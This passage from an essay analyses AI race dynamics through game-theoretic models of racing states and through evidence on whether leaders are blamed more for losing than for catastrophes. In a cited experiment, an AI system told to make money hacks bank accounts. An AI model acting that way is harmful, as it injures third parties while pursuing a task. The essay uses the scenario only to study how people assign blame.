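Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the danger reduces each country's payoff by less than 24, both accelerate. If it reduces it by more, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to. In a later model, RAND's Philip Root similarly finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026).

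In the RAND report's model, a country never holds back alone, however large the danger. The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining a race adds nothing to the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a second racer adds a little to the danger, so a state will pause alone if *C* is high enough. Both models count only the cost to the two racers.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The threat of retaliation can keep both at normal speed, as with Fudenberg and Koh's firms, if AGI is probably many rounds away and ordinary AI products earn more when neither country hurries. This threat matters less as AGI gets closer, so restraint is hardest to maintain when the systems are most dangerous.

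*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons people give for racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army, a rival might bomb the data centres before the project was finished. A system that powerful would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to dominate their own country. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds it, and would build it only for fear that the other will, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

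In one illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing. It should hold back if *q* is more than one in nine, so even poor verification would be enough to justify holding back.

That conclusion depends on the figure of 10. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched states need to be 79 percent sure of each other when *C* is 2, but only 20 percent sure when *C* is 5. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states put their own survival first, and so consider total subordination as bad as human extinction. Without the risks of war and domestic tyranny, *C* would then be zero in Roussel and colleagues' model, and evenly matched states would race. The argument for a trust dilemma therefore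 depends on those risks, which would make even victory unattractive.

### How much would the winner gain?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether reaching AGI first would let a state dominate the others. An army with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's AI, but not one whose AI was a few months behind. Domination would require a large lead, which is hard to keep because rivals can train their own models on a frontrunner's outputs or steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security against theft. A state about to lose could also sabotage its rival's data centres. Winning a war would still take large numbers of drones and other weapons, which even a very capable AI could not build quickly.

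AI that rapidly improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would dominate. They admit that none of these points is conclusive.

In their example, each state at first gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the 4 to 3 because of their doubts about domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. It should therefore still race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a state would do better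 to hold back once it was more than two thirds sure that its rival would too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only which outcomes are better than others. Their case depends more on the claim that one state's racing provokes the other's. They did not think that a true race to AGI was under way in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in it and many leading models were free to download. In October 2026, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they and Matthew Rendall still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States could create the opponent it fears. (Dung also helped write the paper by Roussel and colleagues, so these are not three independent assessments.)

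A state can also reduce the winner's advantage by preparing to come second. If it could survive losing the race, it would have less reason to take risks to avoid losing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, and counter hostile uses of AI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

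### When does a laggard gamble?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard races when it has a fair chance of overtaking. In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find much the same when they model states that learn over time. Each state can deploy a risky version of a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. Victory is worth 0, a disaster −1 and defeat −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states.

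As a simplified case, suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its system now, it has a 39 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing anyway. Deploying therefore lowers the chance of defeat from 100 to 50 percent but adds an 11 percent chance of disaster. If *e* is how bad defeat is relative to disaster, the gamble is worthwhile when 0.5 × *e* exceeds 0.11, which means defeat must be more than 22 percent as bad as disaster. If the laggard's system were weaker and had only a 9 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, that threshold would rise to 55 percent.

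Stafford and colleagues compare the AI race to a footrace, in which runners who are hopelessly behind give up, but those who could still win by cutting a corner are tempted to. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough, the race becomes safer as the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then compete without taking such large risks. When enmity is lower or the laggard's technology is poor, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

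Making the technology safer can also increase the overall danger. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version if doing so carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, but both deploy it at every stage if research cuts that risk below 17 percent. In the model, less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, provided the states settle on the safest outcome available to them.

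Stafford and colleagues get similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, as Cimpeanu and colleagues did for companies.

### Why speed up while admitting the danger?

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are investing faster in AGI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Suppose that safe AGI would be worth $10 trillion to whichever state deployed it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs $1 trillion and has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each state $100 trillion. The first state to deploy can expect

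0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13

or a loss of $13 trillion. That is a terrible investment, but a state that lets its rival go first expects to lose $20 trillion, so it deploys. With these figures, a state will deploy at a loss whenever the prize is worth between $1.25 trillion and about $26 trillion. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Going first leaves the state $7 trillion better off however costly the catastrophe is, because that cost again cancels out.

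A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, letting the rival go first would cost the state $30 trillion, and the advantage of going first grows from $7 trillion to $17 trillion. Tan calls the extra $10 trillion a saviour premium. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a small accident could make both states race harder if it convinced them that a larger one would be worse than they had thought.

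An accident might also lead a state to doubt its own engineers, which would shrink or reverse the premium. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If the rival would wait too, the state is no longer choosing between two gambles, and Roussel and colleagues' thresholds apply.

### What if the rival's victory would harm everyone?

The best argument for racing is that a state's defeat may also harm other countries. If an authoritarian government gained lasting control over the world, people in many countries could lose free elections and live under constant surveillance. A democracy that prevented this would protect them as well as its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy.

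In their example, the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 percent chance of losing control and ending humanity. If it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. The US government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it chooses to build superintelligence.

Suppose that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. The outcomes are then as follows.

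| | The United States builds | The United States holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 2% |
| Chinese dominance | 0% | 18% |
| American dominance | 90% | 0% |
| Nobody builds it | 0% | 80% |

Building halves the US government's own chance of the worst outcome, from 20 to 10 percent, but makes human extinction five times as likely. Whether that is good for Brazilians depends on how they would fare under each power. Building adds 8 percentage points to the risk of extinction and removes 18 points from the risk of Chinese dominance. If American dominance would do Brazilians no harm, they should therefore want the United States to build when Chinese dominance would be at least 44 percent (8/18) as bad for them as extinction. If they thought American dominance was a tenth as bad as extinction, Chinese dominance would have to be at least 94 percent as bad.

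The argument can justify racing only if the rival's victory would be nearly as terrible as extinction or the added danger is small. The winner would also have to use its power well. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a democracy could survive a secret, hurried project that gave a handful of people control over everyone else. Chinese leaders who fear American dominance could make the same argument for their own programme.

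A state's advantage from winning is therefore partly private and partly shared. The US government's choice in the example would also suit people elsewhere if they would lose as much from Chinese dominance as Americans would. If they would lose little, the US government would be risking their lives mainly for its own security.

### Countries with no say

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. The calculation was flawed, but Stafford and colleagues write that physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. Arthur Compton, another physicist on the project, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. People in other countries had no say in whether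 to take this risk.

Countries outside the AI race are in a similar position. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion people in proportion to each country's population, almost 4 billion of the dead would be from outside the United States and China. Smaller accidents can spread across borders too. The US government has developed cyberweapons that criminals then stole and used against people around the world.

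Not all outsiders want AI to stop, since a long delay would deprive them of its benefits too. But they have less reason than the racers to accept danger in order to influence who wins, unless they expect one possible winner to treat them much worse than another would.

Some states can influence the race. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Dutch company supplies the machines that print them. Stafford and colleagues consider whether such countries should help a reckless laggard catch up, or help the frontrunner get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either could make a race safer in their model, but a small mistake about how far behind the laggard is could make the race more dangerous. They think it may be more effective to build institutions that reduce hostility, or to use rewards and penalties to persuade both sides not to deploy the most dangerous systems.

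All these models treat a state as a single person who weighs the whole country's losses. Roussel and colleagues point out that decision-makers are also playing their own games, such as a US president's party trying to win an election within four years. A leader could therefore benefit from a race that harms the country.

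## Why might leaders be blamed more for losing than for a catastrophe?

Presidents and chief executives decide how fast to race, but their rewards and punishments may not match those of the country or company they run. A chief executive can be fired over a bad year that the company survives, and a president may retire long before a policy does its harm. Leaders may therefore expect heavier punishment for losing the AI race than for contributing to a catastrophe, a difference called the blame asymmetry.

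### How much could blame matter?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader can slow down to do more safety work. Slowing down raises the chance of losing the race by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 point. The leader expects to be blamed for 80 percent of defeats but only 20 percent of catastrophes, and would be dismissed if blamed for either.

Slowing down raises the leader's expected blame for losing by 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 and lowers their expected blame for a catastrophe by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so it adds 40 times as much expected blame as it removes.

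Most of that ratio arises because slowing changes the chance of losing ten times as much as it changes the chance of a catastrophe. Even if the leader were blamed for the same share of defeats as of catastrophes, the ratio would be 10 to 1. The asymmetry in blame multiplies this by four.

Even equal blame can lead to a bad decision, because a board can dismiss a chief executive only once, whether the company has lost a market or killed thousands of people. Suppose a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad for a country as defeat, and slowing down would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but raise the risk of defeat by 10. The country should slow down, since the lower risk of catastrophe would justify up to 20 points of added risk of defeat. But a president who would be removed after either outcome, and who cares only about staying in office, would still hurry, because slowing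 down raises the overall chance of removal.

The asymmetry in blame changes this president's decision only in closer cases. Suppose slowing raised the chance of losing by 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of catastrophe by 4. A president who expected equal blame for both would slow down. A president who expected to be blamed for 80 percent of defeats and 20 percent of catastrophes would hurry, because slowing would raise the chance of being blamed for a defeat by 1.6 points and lower the chance of being blamed for a catastrophe by only 0.8.

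There are two ways to make blame equal in the original example, and they have very different effects.

| Share of defeats that bring dismissal | Share of catastrophes that bring dismissal | Net effect of slowing on the chance of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +7.8 points |
| 80% | 80% | +7.2 points |
| 20% | 20% | +1.8 points |

Punishing catastrophes as often as defeats hardly reduces the pressure to hurry. Forgiving most defeats removes more than three quarters of it.

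### Many contributors and no clear author

A chief executive is held responsible when the company falls behind in the race, even if the engineers or investors were more at fault. Blame for an AI catastrophe could spread across several laboratories, their chip suppliers, the customers who gave the system its task and the regulators who allowed its use. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, arguing that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

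In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson adds that the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's faults, so even after investigators have given each person a fair share of the blame, nobody answers for part of the harm. The same could happen in an AI race. In the earlier example, twenty small shortcuts added up to a risk that no single person had chosen.

When many people contribute to a catastrophe, each can also easily say, much as Shulman's racer does, that someone else would have done the same. Thompson rejects this excuse because every participant could use it, and then nobody would be responsible for what they all did. But the excuse can still save a leader's job, even if Thompson is right to reject it.

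Official inquiries often avoid blaming individuals. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but it deliberately did not say which individuals were to blame. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Another commission did try to identify those responsible for the financial crisis that began in 2007, but dissenting members complained that the majority had listed so many that none stood out.

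Experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) suggest that ordinary people also spread blame. Participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the user's blame at about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group read a version in which the system consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Their average rating was 28, even though the user had done the same thing and participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame.

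### Nobody sees the disaster that did not happen

If a hundred leaders, each in a separate race like the one in the example, slowed down, on average ten would lose because of it and one would prevent a catastrophe. The ten defeats would be public, but nobody, including the leader responsible, could tell who had prevented the catastrophe.

In April 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. One of the mistakes Thompson lists is that the rig's operator skipped a certification procedure that might have revealed faults in the equipment. A manager who insisted on that procedure would have spent time and money on it. If the explosion had then not happened, the manager would have had to explain why the well was late, with no disaster to show that the procedure was needed.

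Politicians might get little credit even if voters could see what they had prevented. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians try harder to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to get credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. One resulting strategy is to jump on the bandwagon. A politician who privately doubts the race can avoid a fight by supporting it.

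A catastrophe is a loss too, so sensitivity to losses does not by itself favour haste. It does so when voters can easily connect a defeat to their president's caution but cannot connect a catastrophe to the president's haste. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, observes that a simple negative message about an opponent can be a critical weapon in American politics. "The president let China win" is simpler than explaining how several companies and two governments each added a little to a shared danger.

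### Why it is safer to fail in company

Leaders also have to consider how their decision will look beside everyone else's. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes wrote that if an investor working for a committee or a board ignores the crowd and succeeds, people conclude that the investor is rash. If the investments fail in the short run, which is very likely, the investor gets little mercy. Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

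Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modeled a similar idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore their own information. The key assumption is that able managers all see a piece of the same truth, while less able ones see only noise. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive for copying as sharing the blame.

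Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of all managers are able. Able managers always agree with each other and are right 70 percent of the time. The rest guess and are right half the time. A board watches two managers choose between two options, assumes that both followed their own judgement, and later learns which option was right. It can then work out the chance that the second manager is able.

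| Second manager's choice | Same as the first manager's | Different from the first manager's |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 47% |
| Wrong | 53% | 20% |

Two managers who disagree cannot both be competent, so disagreement lowers the board's opinion of both. As Keynes wrote, a manager who is wrong along with the other therefore has a better reputation than one who is right alone. The second manager to choose does better by copying the first, whichever option turns out to be right.

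In an AI race where almost everyone is hurrying, a chief executive who hurries and contributes to a catastrophe has made the same choice as other respected leaders, while one who slows down and loses has failed alone. The comparison with investing is only approximate, because a board will forgive a shared investment loss more easily than a shared disaster that kills people.

The protection a leader's reputation gets from sharing a mistake with others also depends on able leaders thinking alike. If their judgements were independent, the board would put the chance that a mistaken manager was able at about 38 percent, whether or not others had made the same mistake. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, showed that managers can herd even without this correlation. A manager who wants to be right may copy a colleague because the colleague's choice is evidence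 of which option is right.

Leaders with strong reputations may be freer to act differently from their peers. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which they herd less, because they have more confidence in their own information and a bad outcome does them less damage. A famous founder could therefore slow down at less personal risk than a newly hired chief executive.

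### When the harm comes too late for blame

A leader may no longer be in charge by the time a catastrophe happens. Weaver describes how politicians use delay to escape blame for unpopular decisions. Several European countries have laws that automatically cut pensions or raise the retirement age as people live longer. The politicians who passed them wanted the changes to happen, but far enough in the future that voters would not punish them.

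Delay and shared responsibility can together reduce the blame a leader faces for a catastrophe. If half of all catastrophes happened after the leader had left, and investigators blamed the leader for two fifths of the others, the leader would be blamed for 20 percent of all catastrophes, as in the example. It is harder for a leader to leave before being blamed for losing, because customers and investors can see a company falling behind long before anyone wins.

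Leaders are less likely to escape blame by leaving before a catastrophe if AI develops very quickly. Most leaders who started the 18-month takeoff in Gan's main scenario would still be in charge during its dangerous last months. They could expect to be gone in time only if the danger built up over many years.

Extinction, the worst catastrophe, would leave no voters, boards or courts to blame anyone. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) lists "underdeterrence" among the reasons societies neglect rare catastrophes. Wiener's 2005 review of Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* contrasts such events with the gradual overuse of a shared resource. As fish or timber becomes scarce, prices rise and people have time to make rules and punish those who break them. A sudden disaster may give no such warning, and if it kills everyone, nobody can learn from it.

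Wiener also mentions research suggesting that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks while neglecting routine ones. If voters came to dread AI in this way, they might punish a leader for recklessly adding to the danger before it caused any harm, and even if it never did.

### When would leaders be careful anyway?

If investigators can trace an accident to one company, blame could fall mainly on that company instead of being shared. Carro and Lagnado tested a similar scenario, in which a developer found during testing that its AI system could attack banks but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. A user then told the system to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the user more than the developer, but they judged that the developer had caused the theft about as much as the user had and was better able to foresee it. They judged the developer similarly in a version where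 it had skipped testing altogether.

The experiment involved one developer and stolen money, so blame might spread more widely after a disaster that several laboratories had contributed to. Participants also judged the company, not its chief executive. Even so, the results suggest that an AI developer cannot count on the public to blame only the user or the machine.

Some philosophers also think the problem of many hands is less serious than it looks. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility disappears when people act together. Thompson agrees that investigators can usually identify more responsible individuals than they do. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake if they should have known such mistakes were likely, for example because staff were under pressure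 to finish quickly. A leader who has publicly estimated the chance of disaster, as Amodei has, would find it hard to plead ignorance afterwards.

But dismissing the leader in the example after every catastrophe would not be enough to make them slow down. Slowing down would reduce their expected blame for a catastrophe by 0.01 but increase their expected blame for losing by 0.08. The punishment for a catastrophe would have to be more than eight times as bad as dismissal, which might mean prison or personal ruin.

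A leader's concern for others could outweigh the fear of blame much more easily. On balance, slowing raises the leader's chance of dismissal by 7.8 percentage points and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. Leaders should therefore slow down if they consider a catastrophe more than 7.8 times as bad as losing their job. Almost anyone with a normal concern for strangers would consider a disaster that killed thousands of people that much worse.

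Fear of death could have the same effect. If every catastrophe killed the leader, slowing would add 0.08 dismissals on average and prevent 0.01 deaths, and most people think dying is more than eight times as bad as being out of work. If only one catastrophe in ten killed the leader, death would have to be almost 80 times as bad as dismissal for slowing to be worthwhile to the leader. That comparison is less clear-cut for someone who has built their life around a company.

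Blame is therefore most likely to determine whether leaders slow down when they think doing so would hardly reduce the danger. If slowing down lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points instead of 1, a leader would have to consider a catastrophe about 800 times as bad as dismissal before slowing. Leaders who fear for their jobs also have a motive to believe that their company adds very little to the risk.

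### Would a common rule give leaders cover?

A common rule reduces the chance that caution will lead to defeat, because rivals have to slow down too. It also gives the leader a defence if they lose anyway, since everyone had to obey the same limit. Suppose that slowing under a rule raises the chance of losing by only 1 percentage point, and that boards dismiss leaders for just 20 percent of such defeats. Slowing then adds 0.002 to the leader's expected blame and removes the same amount, so even a slight moral concern would persuade the leader to slow down.

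Politicians sometimes give up control to avoid blame. The US Congress set up commissions to choose which military bases to close, and allowed itself only to accept or reject each list as a whole. Weaver calls this arrangement a "collective fig leaf". It works best when the parties have similar goals and mainly want protection from angry voters. Where they disagree about the goal, as with taxes, Congress has been unwilling to give commissions that much power. An AI speed limit would face the same difficulty if one party thought the danger was serious and the other did not.

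Leaders can also undo the rules that protect them from blame. Swedish and German politicians softened automatic cuts to public pensions before elections. In the United States, President Obama and Republicans in Congress agreed on automatic budget cuts to force themselves to compromise, then backed away from the cuts when they were due in January 2013. If a president could easily suspend a limit on the speed of AI development, voters could blame the president for leaving it in place while a rival pulled ahead. The limit gives a leader good protection from blame only if that leader cannot lift it alone.

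### What evidence would show that the asymmetry is real?

Records of dismissals and elections could show whether boards and voters punish defeat more often than disaster, but only if the cases are comparable. How a board treated a chief executive who lost a market through incompetence is little guide to how it would treat one who lost it through caution. Similarly, the punishment of a leader who was solely responsible for an accident doesn't show what would happen to one of several who contributed to it. Researchers would also have to measure how severe punishments are separately from how often they occur, because a rare prison sentence may deter more than a likely dismissal.

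A cleaner experiment could have some participants read about a chief executive who delays a model for safety and loses the market, and others about one who releases it early and contributes to a disaster. The researchers would vary how many other companies contributed, then ask whether the board should dismiss the chief executive. If leaders are blamed less for a disaster than for losing because many companies share responsibility for the disaster, participants should become more forgiving of it as the number of companies grows, while their response to the defeat should stay the same. Carro and Lagnado's study did not test this because its stories include no such defeat.

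Leaders in a race act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame that boards and voters would actually assign. Board minutes, private messages and pay contracts could reveal those expectations. A contract that pays a bonus for launching first and nothing for a justified delay would be strong evidence of how a company's directors intend to judge its leader.

Researchers could also compare leaders who are easy to dismiss with those who are not, such as founders who control most of the votes or presidents in their last term. If leaders hurry because they fear blame, secure leaders should be more willing to slow down than insecure ones with similar views about the danger. Founders may also be more optimistic and own more of the company, so the comparison would have to account for both differences.

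If a leader were willing to slow down under a common rule but not alone, that would not be enough to show that blame is the cause. The two firms in the original example would make the same choice to protect their profits, even if nobody blamed their leaders.

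## Are politicians and executives in fact punished that way?

The leader in the earlier example expected blame for 80 percent of defeats but only 20 percent of catastrophes. Those figures were invented. Wars, elections and boardroom dismissals provide real evidence of how often leaders are punished for defeats and for disasters, although none of them is quite like an AI race. Some leaders do lose their jobs for falling behind, but some also lose them over disasters that people can trace to a particular company or decision.

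### Leaders who lose wars

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) examined how national leaders left office and what happened to them over the following year. Some left regularly, for example by losing an election or reaching the end of a term, while others left irregularly, mostly through coups. Of those who left regularly, 8 percent suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those who left irregularly.

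Defeat in war made an irregular exit much more likely but had no significant effect on the chance of a regular one. The table gives estimates for leaders who had come to power irregularly. A mixed regime combines democratic and autocratic features.

| Chance of irregular removal | If the leader stays at peace | If the leader starts a war and loses it |
|---|---|---|
| President of a democracy, within one year | 6% | 15% |
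| President of a democracy, within five years | 15% | 29% |
| Leader of a mixed regime, within one year | 15% | 37% |
| Leader of a mixed regime, within five years | 33% | 62% |

Four in five irregular exits end in punishment, so when a mixed-regime leader loses a war, their chance of being ousted and then exiled, jailed or killed within a year rises from about 12 to about 30 percent.

An elected leader of a stable democracy has much less to fear. A prime minister who took office by the normal rules and stayed at peace had a 92 percent chance of leaving regularly within five years and a 5 percent chance of leaving irregularly. Winning a war did not guarantee re-election either. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections soon after winning wars, because voters also cared about other things. If losing an AI race is like losing a war, a US president risks early retirement at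 worst, and may not face even that risk.

These averages combine leaders who started a war with leaders who inherited one. *Peace at What Price?* (Croco, 2015) finds that leaders whom people can credibly link to the decision to fight are significantly more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win. *War outcomes and leader tenure* (Croco and Weeks, 2016) reports that in democracies, the outcome of a war affects how long these "culpable" leaders stay in office, while elsewhere it affects only culpable leaders whom domestic rivals are able to remove. Fear of removal may therefore explain little about how fast a country develops AI if its leader is very secure.

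A president who deliberately slowed AI development would be responsible for that choice, and could expect more blame for losing the race than a successor who inherited the lost position. But the evidence from wars does not clearly show that haste is politically safer, because a leader who starts a war and loses it has also chosen a dangerous course and got people killed. That is at least as similar to racing and causing a catastrophe as to being careful and falling behind. A better comparison would use leaders who lost something important because they refused to fight.

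The war studies suggest that fear of punishment is most dangerous when a leader is already losing. Goemans found in earlier work that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after realising that they were losing, because they feared what would happen to them if they stopped. Prorok similarly argues that in civil wars between 1980 and 2010, government and rebel leaders who were responsible for a losing war had reason to prolong it in the hope of a reversal. A leader who has promised to win the AI race and is now behind could likewise decide that a reckless gamble would add nothing to the punishment they already expect.

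### Do voters reward prevention?

Slowing AI to make it safer is a form of prevention, and an influential study of US elections suggests that voters do not reward prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. It separates spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. It compares each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties do not affect the result.

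When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. On these estimates, the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage, or about $400,000 for every $27,000 spent.

The federal government spent accordingly, with 28 cents going to preparedness for every dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because critics of its response to a 1989 earthquake and to Hurricane Andrew had focused on its failure to help victims afterwards.

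Delay does not seem to be the main reason for the voters' indifference, because they ignored even projects that a president started and finished within one term. The damage from disasters had no clear effect on the vote either, but presidents don't cause disasters such as hurricanes. Voters could be less forgiving about an AI disaster if the president had urged companies to go faster.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention before relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when the Covid pandemic was less prominent, gave similar results.

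The researchers also asked people whether they would vote to re-elect an imaginary governor. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief, even though respondents read that the governor had increased taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures purely about disaster prevention to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with about 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put to voters at those elections.

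Both studies can be right. People in the survey knew what the governor had done, but real voters seldom hear about a flood wall before a flood. Voters may want prevention and still fail to reward it because they don't know who provided it. After severe flooding in one large US city, residents' views of how well the government had prepared their neighbourhood were associated with whether they opposed the mayor. Voters can therefore judge preparation when a recent disaster has made them notice it.

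Politicians also misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, state legislators typically think the public cares more about help after disasters than about preparing for them. A politician who neglects prevention may therefore be trying to avoid a punishment that voters would not impose.

Neither study tests the hardest part of slowing AI, which is that it could help another country overtake the United States. Building a flood wall in Texas carries no such risk. Voters who approve of prevention when the only cost is higher taxes might think differently if an opponent could say that caution had let China win.

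### Blame for catastrophes that never happened

Leaders get little credit for preventing a disaster that nobody sees, but they can still be blamed for one that nearly happened. *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?* (Roese, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,927 Americans in total. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026), participants read about six imaginary catastrophes, including a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States and a pandemic that killed a third of Americans. Some read that these events had nearly happened, and others read that they had been remote possibilities. Everyone then rated how much blame Presidents Trump and Biden deserved.

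Participants blamed the presidents more for the close calls, especially the president they opposed. *Polarized imagination* (Epstude, Effron and Roese, 2022) had reported the same pattern. But when asked how much credit a president deserved because a catastrophe had not happened, people gave no more to the president they supported than to the one they opposed.

So an AI near miss could hurt a president politically before anybody died. The effect may be small in practice, because the people most eager to blame a president would have voted for the other party anyway. The wording of the questions also encouraged blame, since participants were asked how much a president deserved for "nearly allowing" the North Korean attack. They rated only presidents, not companies or foreign governments that might share the responsibility. After a real near miss at an AI company, voters would need to learn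 how close it came to disaster, and the company would have a strong reason to play it down.

### What costs a chief executive the job?

Boards are more likely to force out a chief executive when the whole industry does badly, although economists long assumed that a sensible board would ignore shared bad luck and judge its chief executive against competitors. In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that the chance of a forced departure doubled when an industry's performance fell from the best tenth to the worst tenth. A company's own performance, apart from that of its peers, also strongly predicts dismissal (Jenter and Kanaan, online appendix, 2014).

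The second finding supports the fear of falling behind, since boards do fire chief executives whose companies do worse than their rivals. The first finding casts doubt on Keynes's view that it is safer to fail alongside others, because many chief executives in this sample lost their jobs in years when their whole industry did badly. If several AI companies rushed and caused a disaster that ruined the industry, their boards might not accept "everyone was doing it" as a defence. This evidence is only suggestive, because a bad year for profits is very different from a catastrophe.

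Boards also judge decisions by how they turn out, even when the outcome was mostly luck. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) calls this outcome bias and recommends that boards pay more attention to how a chief executive made a decision. In AI companies, this bias favours shortcuts that carry a small risk of catastrophe. If a shortcut adds a 1 percent risk, then 99 times in 100 the board sees only that the company moved faster. A chief executive who loses customers by being careful is still judged on that loss.

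Older studies found that a chief executive whose company performs in the worst tenth is only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to be forced out in a given year than one whose company performs in the best tenth. Over five such years, the extra risk would add up to between 10 and 27 percent, far below the 80 percent in the example. But these figures don't count executives who announce a retirement because results are poor, and losing an AI race could be worse for a company than five ordinary bad years.

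Boards also punish executives for accidents when the cause is clear. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019.

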